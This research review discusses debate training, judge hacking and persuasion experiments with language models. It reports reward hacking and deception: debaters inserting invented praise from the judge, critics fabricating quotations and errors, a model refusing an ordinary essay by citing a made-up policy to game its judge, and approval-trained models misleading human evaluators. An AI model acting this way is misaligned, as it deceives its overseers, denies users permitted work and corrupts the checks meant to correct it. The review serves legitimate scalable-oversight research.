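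(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct. In the earlier hypothetical example, where the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the coefficient falls from 0.58 to 0.25.

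Something similar happened in the baseline. Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to sound authoritative, to declare problems flawed, and to insert fake comments from Bob or the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and later almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

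In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. The right answer is 704. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch, but the secretary may already have typed it, or the boss may bring it later in the afternoon. After her solution, Alice added invented remarks from "Bob", who could find no flaw, and "the judge", who found the reasoning clean and easy to follow. The real judge repeated her reasoning and voted for her.

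Kenton and colleagues found that when a model trained on the judge's votes, its gains in reward carried over to new problems better than when it trained on verifiable rewards. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. They warn that a fairly small number of problems on which the model can fool the judge could therefore have a large effect on its behaviour on other problems.

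With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge worked through her solutions step by step. The correlation between its judgments and the truth stayed stable for much longer than in the baseline, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

### Closing 45% of the gap

Alice's peak accuracy on the held-out problems was 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with verifiable rewards. Debate therefore beat the no-critic baseline by 2.11 percentage points, which is 45% of the 4.67-point gain from verifiable rewards.

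The percentage is uncertain because it combines three runs of the baseline and four of debate with only one run of verifiable rewards. If another such run had peaked one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, even though some problems are harder than others. They consider the stability of Alice's accuracy more important than its peak.

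The stability might instead be due to slower learning. To keep two players' training steady, the team reduced the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. She therefore learned more slowly, and may also have taken longer to discover how to hack the judge. A baseline with equally slow learning would help to separate this effect from Bob's influence. However, when the team matched earlier versions of Alice against later versions of Bob, and vice versa, Alice seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%, which is some evidence that the debaters were no longer changing much.

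Other attempts to prevent judge hacking did worse than the baseline. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better one, she hacked the judge faster. When she had to lay out her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### What the critic learned

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. In most runs, his instructions described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions and object only to serious mistakes. Another version told him to present the strongest case against Alice. After training, Bob behaved the same way under both, because his reward was higher whenever the judge voted against her.

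Some of Bob's critiques were good. In one debate, Alice looked for the smallest possible value of an expression and assumed that one of its parts could reach a certain limit. Bob pointed out in a few sentences that it could not, and the judge checked this and ruled against her. Bob also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. The judge also rejected some of his false critiques. When he accused Alice of contradicting herself in a correct solution, the judge worked through the algebra and sided with her.

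A weaker judge was much easier to fool. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems alone. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge sooner than it hacked the normal one. A critique from Bob slowed the decline in accuracy, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. Training with the weak judge and a rebuttal produced almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, which already performed well without it.

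The debates before the weak judge were poor, however. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solutions, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. In her rebuttals, Alice did much the same and made accusations against Bob. Kenton and colleagues admit that this is not the behaviour they had hoped for. In mathematics, a trainer can use Alice's solutions and discard the rest of the debate. But one model plays both parts, so it learned to make up quotations as well as solve the problems, at least when playing Bob.

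The team then instructed the debaters to be dishonest, telling Alice to give wrong answers and hide her mistakes. At first she obeyed, sometimes clumsily, and in one solution she wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Her accuracy therefore started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as before, with and without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than following the instruction.

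Bob did not reform in the same way. When the team told him to push the weak judge towards the wrong verdict, he was vague and pedantic at first and often missed Alice's obvious mistakes. Later in training he invented arithmetic errors, and the judge believed him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. The proposer in the Qwen experiment also learned despite the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one merely told to.

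### Why the critic needs a word limit

All of these results depend on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The team then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward from any debater who went over. This restored the balance, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated again. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the trainer restricts the debaters.

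The word limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. A critic can often point out a calculation error in 100 words, but probably can't make an objection to Addition and also explain why the obvious replies fail. Kenton and colleagues would like to find protocols, or strong enough judges, that allow longer critiques without making the judge easier to exploit.

It would also be harder to know when a limit is needed. In mathematics, the team could check whether the solutions Bob defeated were correct. In a debate about ethics, a critic who almost always won might be exploiting the judge, or might be right that none of the proposed answers was good. Shortening the critiques until each side won about half the time would balance the game, but it would not provide evidence that the verdicts were right.

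In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob, the critic, against a fixed Alice and used the correct answers to set his reward, so he had no incentive to mislead. He learned to decide whether Alice was right reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdict was too hard to change.

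Part of the difficulty may be that a flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so finding a mistake in a debater's reasoning does not show that the debater should lose. The judge may have to solve the whole problem to be sure. Debate was supposed to let the judge check only one small step, so this removes some of its advantage.

### Where the 2026 experiments disagree

| | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment | Kenton and colleagues |
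|---|---|---|---|
| Main debater model | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | Mathematics, mostly easy for the debaters | 28 programming, proof and puzzle questions | Harder mathematics |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
| Length of critiques | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words |
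| Proposer accuracy | Higher than without a critic, with the weaker judge | Generally higher than without a critic | Peak 2.1 points higher than without a critic, then stable |
| Judge hacking | Critic made the judge reject correct solutions | Critic reduced it on programming and proofs | Critic reduced it, given a word limit |
| Training the critic | Not tested separately | No clear benefit | Apparently essential |

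The experiments show that a critic can make the proposer more accurate, but their results differ on whether debate protects the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that it did, while in the Qwen experiment the critic made the judge worse.

The results differ partly because of how training went without a critic. In the DeepMind study, Alice began to hack the judge and her accuracy fell, so there was a decline for Bob, the critic, to prevent. The Qwen experiment had no such decline, since the proposer's accuracy kept rising even without a critic.

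Kenton and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve nearly all of its problems before training began, which may have pushed the critic towards dishonesty. If the proposer gets 95 out of 100 problems right, a critic that objects only to real mistakes can win at most five debates, compared with 30 if the proposer gets 70 right. The critic can win more than that only by getting correct solutions rejected.

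The judges also differed. The normal DeepMind judge reasoned at length and could solve two thirds of the problems on its own. After the team weakened it, Bob won by bluffing and writing in capital letters, much as the Qwen critic did with its own weak judge. The Qwen critic could also write several times as much as Bob. Bob's early critiques, written without a word limit, overwhelmed even the stronger judge. Speaking last probably helped the Qwen critic, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also spoke last in the main DeepMind debates.

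Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment found that a critic that only followed its instructions did about as well as one that picked its most damaging critiques. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, debates with an untrained critic did no better than runs with no critic, and neither did debates that could end in a draw. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the model it critiques.

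Differences in the critics' initial behavior and ability may explain part of this. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, so the critic attacked every solution from the start. Bob often conceded early in training and had to learn to attack. The untrained critics at DeepMind may also have been no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and Elasky and colleagues found that debate does not help in that case.

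Best-of-N also gives the proposer no chance to learn a general trick, which may matter even more. A fixed critic can cope with a proposer that picks the best of ten solutions to a single problem. Over a long training run, the proposer could find a kind of mistake that this critic always misses and use it on every problem, unless the critic learns to catch it. Arcadia Alignment does not claim to have settled whether training the critic helps, and suggests that it might start to help once the proposer is under much more pressure to win. A long training run with a fixed critic that is good at finding mistakes and always attacks would test this. If such a critic were enough, trainers could keep it fixed, and it would never learn to exploit the judge.

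## Whether training gains reach questions nobody can check

The 2026 training runs all used questions with known answers, so they do not show whether debate training would make a model reason better about the Repugnant Conclusion. A trainer could hold debates about mathematics and programming and hope that a habit of sound argument carries over to philosophy, or hold debates about philosophy itself and reward the winner.

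To test whether the habit carries over, a trainer could take three copies of a model, training one through debates on mathematics and another on the same problems with verifiable rewards, and giving the third no extra training. All three would then write about philosophical questions. Philosophers would grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, judging narrow points such as whether an objection is new or whether a term changes its meaning halfway through. Carlsmith thinks philosophers often agree on points like these. If the debate-trained copy beat only the untrained one, the extra mathematics training might explain the improvement. If it beat both, the improvement probably came from debate itself.

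A limited search found no study that has measured transfer from debate training to philosophical questions. In the DeepMind runs, gains in reward carried over to new problems better when the reward came from a judge's votes than when it was verifiable. This is worrying because, if it also holds between subjects, a model's skill at impressing judges could carry over to philosophy without its rigour.

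Debating philosophy directly requires something else, which is that winning more debates goes together with being right more often. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes this condition as

∇θ E[J(πθ, πadv)] · v_truth > 0.

J is the judge's score for a debater πθ against an opponent πadv. The gradient ∇θJ is the change in the debater's parameters θ that raises its expected score fastest, and v_truth is the direction of change that makes it more accurate. Their product is positive if a small step along the gradient also makes the debater more accurate. A trainer can check this only on questions with known answers.

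### DebateGPT

Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, took the direct route. They trained a language model, DebateGPT, to debate itself on open-ended topics. A scoring method called ArgRank replaced both the judge and the ground truth. It has three steps:

1. A small language model that specialises in comparing sentences rates how far each statement in the debate supports each of the others, from 0 for an outright attack to 1 for full support.
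2. PageRank, the algorithm that Google originally used to rank web pages, turns these ratings into a score for each statement. A statement scores well if other high-scoring statements support it.
3. ArgRank averages the scores of each debater's statements and scales the averages so that they add up to 1.

The idea comes from coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. Bricman and colleagues needed a standard like this because, without agreed premises, a debater could win by denying everything.

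A program set up each debate with random numbers of debaters, rounds and facts that belonged to no side. It also set how much each debater gained or lost from the others' success. For example, a debater who scored 0.8 against an opponent's 0.2 might receive 1.1 times its own score minus 0.3 times the opponent's, or 0.82. One model wrote every debater's lines. Training made the model more likely to produce the statements that earned high rewards, and the updated model then wrote new debates.

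The final version won 38 of its 64 debates (59%) against the original model. Two equally good versions would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the model got better even at winning debates.

It is even weaker evidence of better arguments, because ArgRank is a poor judge. The team used ChatGPT to write 35 debates, and three team members voted on who won each one. ArgRank agreed with the majority 54% of the time, which is close to chance. An older method, in which people translated the arguments into formal logic by hand and specified which premises to prefer, agreed 80% of the time. The tests of DebateGPT measured how often it won, not whether the positions it defended were true.

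Part of the problem was the model that rated support between statements. Bricman and colleagues tested several sizes of it on valid arguments such as "If the dog detects an intruder, it barks; it does not bark; so it has not detected an intruder." They compared these with similar but invalid arguments, such as concluding that the dog does not bark because it has not detected an intruder. That is invalid because the dog might bark at something else. The smallest model could tell the two patterns apart somewhat better than chance, but the largest could not. When the team rearranged the sentences into valid arguments with strange premises, such as that the dog barks only when there is no intruder, models of every size did about as well as guessing.

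The models had apparently learned which conclusions sound sensible rather than which ones follow from the premises. That is a serious fault in a judge of philosophy, because a valid argument can have a conclusion that sounds absurd to most people, as Alice's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion does.

ArgRank would also be easy to exploit by repeating a point. Suppose Alice and Bob each make two statements, and the only related pair is Alice's, because her second statement paraphrases her first. With PageRank's usual settings, Alice would score about 0.56 and Bob 0.44, though she has made half as many distinct points.

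Bricman and colleagues expected DebateGPT to argue like a lawyer for whichever side it was given. They hoped that equally skilled advocates on every side would reveal which position was strongest. But a position can survive every attack without being true. They acknowledge in their final chapter that concluding a position is true because nobody can coherently challenge it requires the principle of sufficient reason, which says that every truth has a reason. They add that a debate could not prove this principle without assuming it.

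### When the evaluator can be fooled

A trainer could use people as the judges instead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models trained for human approval with no critic to challenge them. The models learned to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Their rewards came from stand-ins for human evaluators, such as a model trained to predict people's ratings.

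The team then had people evaluate the models' work from before and after training. For the stories, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. On the story questions, training with one of the rewards raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65%. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tend to try.

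These evaluators had little time, while Wen and colleagues could rely on people with unlimited time to establish the right answers. More time would probably have helped the evaluators too. It is less likely to help with Addition, which philosophers have studied for decades without settling it.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a similar test with a model as the evaluator. A small model answered primary-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on those judgements, without seeing the correct answers. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

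Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason first and was usually right, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap had to be small because it can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. If a model gets 80% of its answers right, judge hacking can raise its approval at most 20 points above its accuracy. On philosophical questions, nobody knows what share of a model's answers is wrong.

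Zhou's judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to work out the answer for itself as part of checking, but only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. This works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers are easy to match. A judge who first wrote down a view on Addition would reward the debaters who shared that view. Zhou did not test debate, and notes that an opponent might expose errors that a lone judge misses.

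### A stronger judge that was also fooled

Using a better judge to check for judge hacking can fail, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used ordinary requests, such as for essays and advice, that have no correct answer to check against. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to predict the score from 0 to 9 it would give each response. Some of these judges reasoned at length before giving a score, and others gave one immediately.

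Before the judges were used for training, the best immediate judge scored 88 out of 100 for agreement with the gold standard on a test set, and the best reasoning judge scored 89. Models trained on the immediate judges' scores soon earned nearly full marks from those judges, but their ratings from the gold standard kept falling. Models trained on the reasoning judges' scores earned high marks from both those judges and the gold standard.

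When the researchers read the responses, they found that the apparent success came from a trick that fooled the gold standard. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused, cited an invented platform policy against writing text, and added a note praising its refusal as correct. It used the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 responses they inspected. The gold standard was still fooled after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn it about the trick.

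So was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as a judge, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of the much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The reasoning judges had been trained on the gold standard's reasoning, and when Liu and colleagues left out that step, the resulting models no longer scored highly under the gold standard. The judges may therefore have learned the gold standard's weaknesses as well as its standards.

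This experiment had no critic. A critic could have explained in one sentence that the policy did not exist, which is a point in favour of debate. But a person noticed the trick only because it was so blatant. If a model learned to defend Addition by quietly shifting the meaning of "a life worth living", a stronger judge might approve, and so might a human reader.

### Self-play on open-ended tasks

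Most self-play research uses tasks that a program can check, according to the survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026). Two other papers from 2026 try to go beyond such tasks, though neither trains models on philosophical debates.

*SCOPE* (2026) applies self-play to writing, research reports and complex questions, without human-written prompts or reference answers. The model judges its own work against rubrics (lists of criteria for a good response), and the paper reports gains that transfer between open-ended tasks. Zhou's experiment went wrong because the model judged itself in the same way. Liu and colleagues gave their immediate judges detailed rubrics and the models still hacked them, though rubrics might make a judge harder to fool.

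*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) uses a method called SpyRL, which turns an open-ended task into a game where the players have different information and one of them is a spy. There is a definite answer to who the spy is, so a program can compute the rewards without judging quality. The design assumes that players need to be good at the original task to do well in the game.

It is hard to see what the game would be for philosophy. Suppose every player except the spy had read about world A+, and all of them had to discuss whether Z is better than A. Players could catch the spy by noticing who seemed not to know about A+. This game would reward careful reading and well-chosen hints, but a player could excel at it without having any idea whether Addition is true.

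### The case for optimism

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. The essay is about AI in general rather than debate training, but its arguments are relevant to both routes.

One argument starts from the fact that people already know things nobody can check, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, but the general intelligence it produced also gave us some philosophical insight. Developers can aim at philosophical ability more directly, so AI systems should end up with more of it.

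But almost everyone agrees about the age of the universe, so the example doesn't show that we can find the answer when careful people disagree. The essay also gives a disputed example, the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter tosses a coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that it landed heads? Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer is one third. Philosophers who say one half can just as sincerely claim to know they are right, and at least one side is wrong.

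Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, is a better example from the essay. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers now know it is false. Bob's first principle in the population debate ranked outcomes the same way, and Alice attacked it with a counterexample. Looking for counterexamples to general claims is a skill that mathematics also teaches, so it seems the most likely skill to carry over from debates on checkable questions, if anything does.

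The comparison with evolution could also favour debate. Bricman and colleagues cite a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that human reasoning evolved for arguing, both to persuade others and to be persuaded only when appropriate. If that is right, something like debate helped to produce whatever philosophical ability we have. But our ancestors also had to listen, and those who believed every persuasive speaker presumably suffered for it. In the debate experiments, the judge usually stays fixed and is not penalised when a debater fools it.

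The essay also proposes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers would grade AI models on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions, and the resulting models would grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to see that Parfit's philosophy is very good than to write philosophy at his level.

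This is true, but a model, unlike Parfit, would go through thousands of rounds of training on its graders' approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people became worse at spotting a model's wrong answers after it was trained to win approval. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a small model learned to fool a much larger one. Every rung of the ladder would put the same pressure on its graders, and after the first rung the graders would be models.

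Another plan in the essay comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason by different rules, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test the systems in areas like mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to the one that did best.

This is a version of the hope that good habits carry over, and it would at least rule out systems that reason badly about everything. It might not help developers choose between two that reason well. Suppose one system accepts Addition because the premise seems obvious, and another rejects it because the Repugnant Conclusion seems obviously false. Both could prove the same theorems and make the same forecasts, so developers could not tell from their scores which one to ask. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning may not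 lead to the right moral view unless it starts from the right intuitions.

The essay suggests trusting the systems where they converge. Their convergence is stronger evidence if they make their mistakes independently. Zhou had judges from three model families, made by different companies, assess the same wrong answers. All three accepted 581 of them, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. Moral intuitions that the systems all picked up from human writing could produce the same kind of agreement.

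Some parts of philosophical skill have checkable answers, and developers could test those now. One is judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of how plausible it sounds, as in the arguments about the dog. A trainer could write similar arguments about ethics, some valid with absurd conclusions and others invalid with appealing ones, and give them to a model before and after debate training on mathematics. Scientific controversies that later evidence settled would make a harder test, because the model would also have to decide which premises to believe.

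## Persuasion experiments on contested propositions

If people judged philosophical debates, training on their verdicts would teach models to use whatever changes people's minds. Researchers have measured what persuades people on questions that divide the public, such as whether scientists should experiment on animals. Most of these experiments resemble consultancy more than debate, but they show how much a debater could sway human judges without being right.

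### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans each debate one of 30 propositions online, with GPT-4 or another participant. The software assigned sides at random, regardless of participants' own views. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

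When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two humans. If 40% of people moved towards a human opponent's view, about 55% would move towards GPT-4's. Without the information, the odds were only 22% higher than in human debates, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it, but after fixing a calculation error, they conclude in an *Author Correction* (2026) that this difference is not significant. GPT-4's advantage over humans may therefore not be due to personalisation.

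The advantage was also not significant on the ten topics people felt most strongly about, but those topics supplied only a third of the data, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The participants were debaters rather than judges, and in every condition except personalised GPT-4 they tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. A judge who only reads a debate might be easier to persuade.

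The choice of topics makes this study more relevant to philosophy than most. In a working paper on the same experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain that they wanted propositions anyone could argue about without looking things up. They excluded whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, because it requires data, but kept whether to use animals in scientific research. They instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It wrote less than the human debaters and used more analytical language. The humans told more stories and appealed more often to what they had in common with their opponent.

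### More facts, fewer of them true

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared the participants' agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a control group's.

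Each model received one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the person added less than half a point on average.

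Models that made more checkable claims persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points per claim, but the extra claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and a fact-checking model rated 62% of them accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were rated accurate. A typical conversation therefore contained more than nine inaccurate claims when the model was told to provide information, compared with about two otherwise.

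Selecting for persuasion had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. Other models then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction, a form of best-of-N. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Khan and colleagues had also selected for persuasiveness, and their judges became more accurate, but their debaters faced an opponent and a program checked the debaters' quotations.

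False claims do not seem to persuade people more than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, they found no sign that those with more false claims were more persuasive. The more likely explanation is that a model's claims become less accurate when it produces as many as possible.

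### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with expert human persuaders. The experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They helped choose the ten policy issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or a model.

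Ordinary online workers shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and the models by about 13. The debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what a model would have said at each point in their own conversations. Afterward they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement. In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, compared with 21 pence for talking to a model.

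The models' advantage came from how much they could write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, and the models produced almost 300 in under a second. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Across the conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

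*Just the Facts* (2026) tested several ways of weakening a model that talks people out of conspiracy theories. Cutting its replies to about half their length made no detectable difference, and neither did removing the instruction to persuade, as long as the model could still give relevant facts and counterarguments. Only taking away the facts clearly reduced the effect, so the effect probably came from the model's claims rather than the number of words.

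When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Debate training rewards the verdict a judge gives straight after the debate. A trainer who wants the judge's considered view, as the method of reflective equilibrium requires, may therefore be rewarding opinions that the judge will later drop. But people forget good arguments too, so a return to the old opinion does not show that it was right.

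### Persuasion in both directions

These experiments measure attitude change (how far people move towards the side a persuader has to defend) rather than the accuracy of a judge. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 argued both for and against animal research, and persuading someone counted as a success either way. If the proposition has a correct answer, some of those successes moved people away from it.

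The distinction is easier to see when the truth is known. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked almost 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of these theories false. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory. Arguing for it raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. If a coin toss decided the model's side, many people would change their minds, but average belief would barely move. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a similar result for a quiz, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made people more accurate when it argued for right answers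 and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when it argued for them, about two thirds less than without the instruction, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against them. On factual questions, a trainer could give true answers some of the same advantage by penalising false claims. This would not help much in the debate about worlds A and Z, because a fact-checker cannot mark Addition true or false.

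### What an opponent adds

The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an opponent corrects one-sided persuasion. They recruited 68 American judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. Debate and consultancy each had three rounds, in which the models cited sources and the judge could ask questions. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each format.

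Average accuracy rose by seven points after debate and fell slightly after consultancy. But the study's detailed results imply that the consultancy average combines two large, opposite effects. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it defended the wrong one. As in the conspiracy experiment, a single persuader moved people about as far from the truth as towards it.

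When judges heard both sides, accuracy ended at 70%. The opponent prevented most of the harm a misleading consultant does, but also most of the benefit of an honest one. A judge who knew the consultant was honest would do better without the debate. But trainers usually can't tell whether a consultant is honest, and in that case debate is clearly better.

Debate's main benefit was that it made judges less likely to give up correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancy sessions. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes among judges who were confident at the start. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancy sessions, a difference that could easily be chance. For sceptical judges, debate's overall advantage over consultancy was under five points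 and not significant.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, though not by much in absolute terms. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard only one side. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

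Before any debate, the sceptics were right 62% of the time and the mainstream judges 64%, so their general views hardly affected their answers to these specific claims. Carro and colleagues wrote statements for which judges' answers did depend on their general beliefs, and debate left most of the mistaken judges with the wrong answer. The COVID-19 result is therefore weak evidence about judges whose convictions favour one side, as a committed utilitarian's might in population ethics.

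### Model judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each human judge, using instructions that described the person's age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, these persona judges were right 77% of the time if the debaters did not know the persona and 79% if they did. The human judges were right 70% of the time, as was GPT-4o without a persona. Debate beat consultancy for every kind of judge. The researchers repeated the test with claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

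The persona judges were more accurate than people, but they agreed with the people they imitated on only 66% of debates. Two judges with these levels of accuracy who made their mistakes independently would agree about 61% of the time, so the personas captured little of what was particular to each person. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people slightly more often, at 68%, on whether a claim was true or false.

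This matters for the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, in which a model stands in for the human judge during training. On COVID-19 claims, the researchers had the answers, so they could tell that the persona judges' departures from human judgement were improvements on average. If a simulated judge rejected Addition more often than people do, nobody could tell whether it was judging better than they do or imitating them badly.

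### Can the other side keep up?

If people reward whoever offers the most facts, training on their verdicts will teach debaters to pile up claims, some of them false. One reply is that in self-play the opponent is the same model, so it can produce just as many facts and point out which of the first debater's claims are false.

The models in the 2026 experiments were no more persuasive than champion debaters once they had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. If two equally able copies of a model debated with the same word limit, neither would have an advantage in volume. But the judge would be no better at telling true claims from false ones. Both sides could present a long list of claims that the judge can't check, so the truth would win only if the opponent's corrections of false claims were effective.

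There is some evidence that rebuttal can undo the effect of false claims. In the conspiracy experiment, people whom GPT-4o had persuaded of a theory then had a second conversation, in which it rebutted the false claims from the first. Their belief fell by 15 points, to slightly below where it had been before either conversation. However, Costello and colleagues told them that the model had misled them, and nobody defended the original claims. In a debate, the debater who made the false claims would accuse its opponent of making things up, and the judge would have to decide which to believe. Critic models trained to win have also learned to invent mistakes in correct answers.

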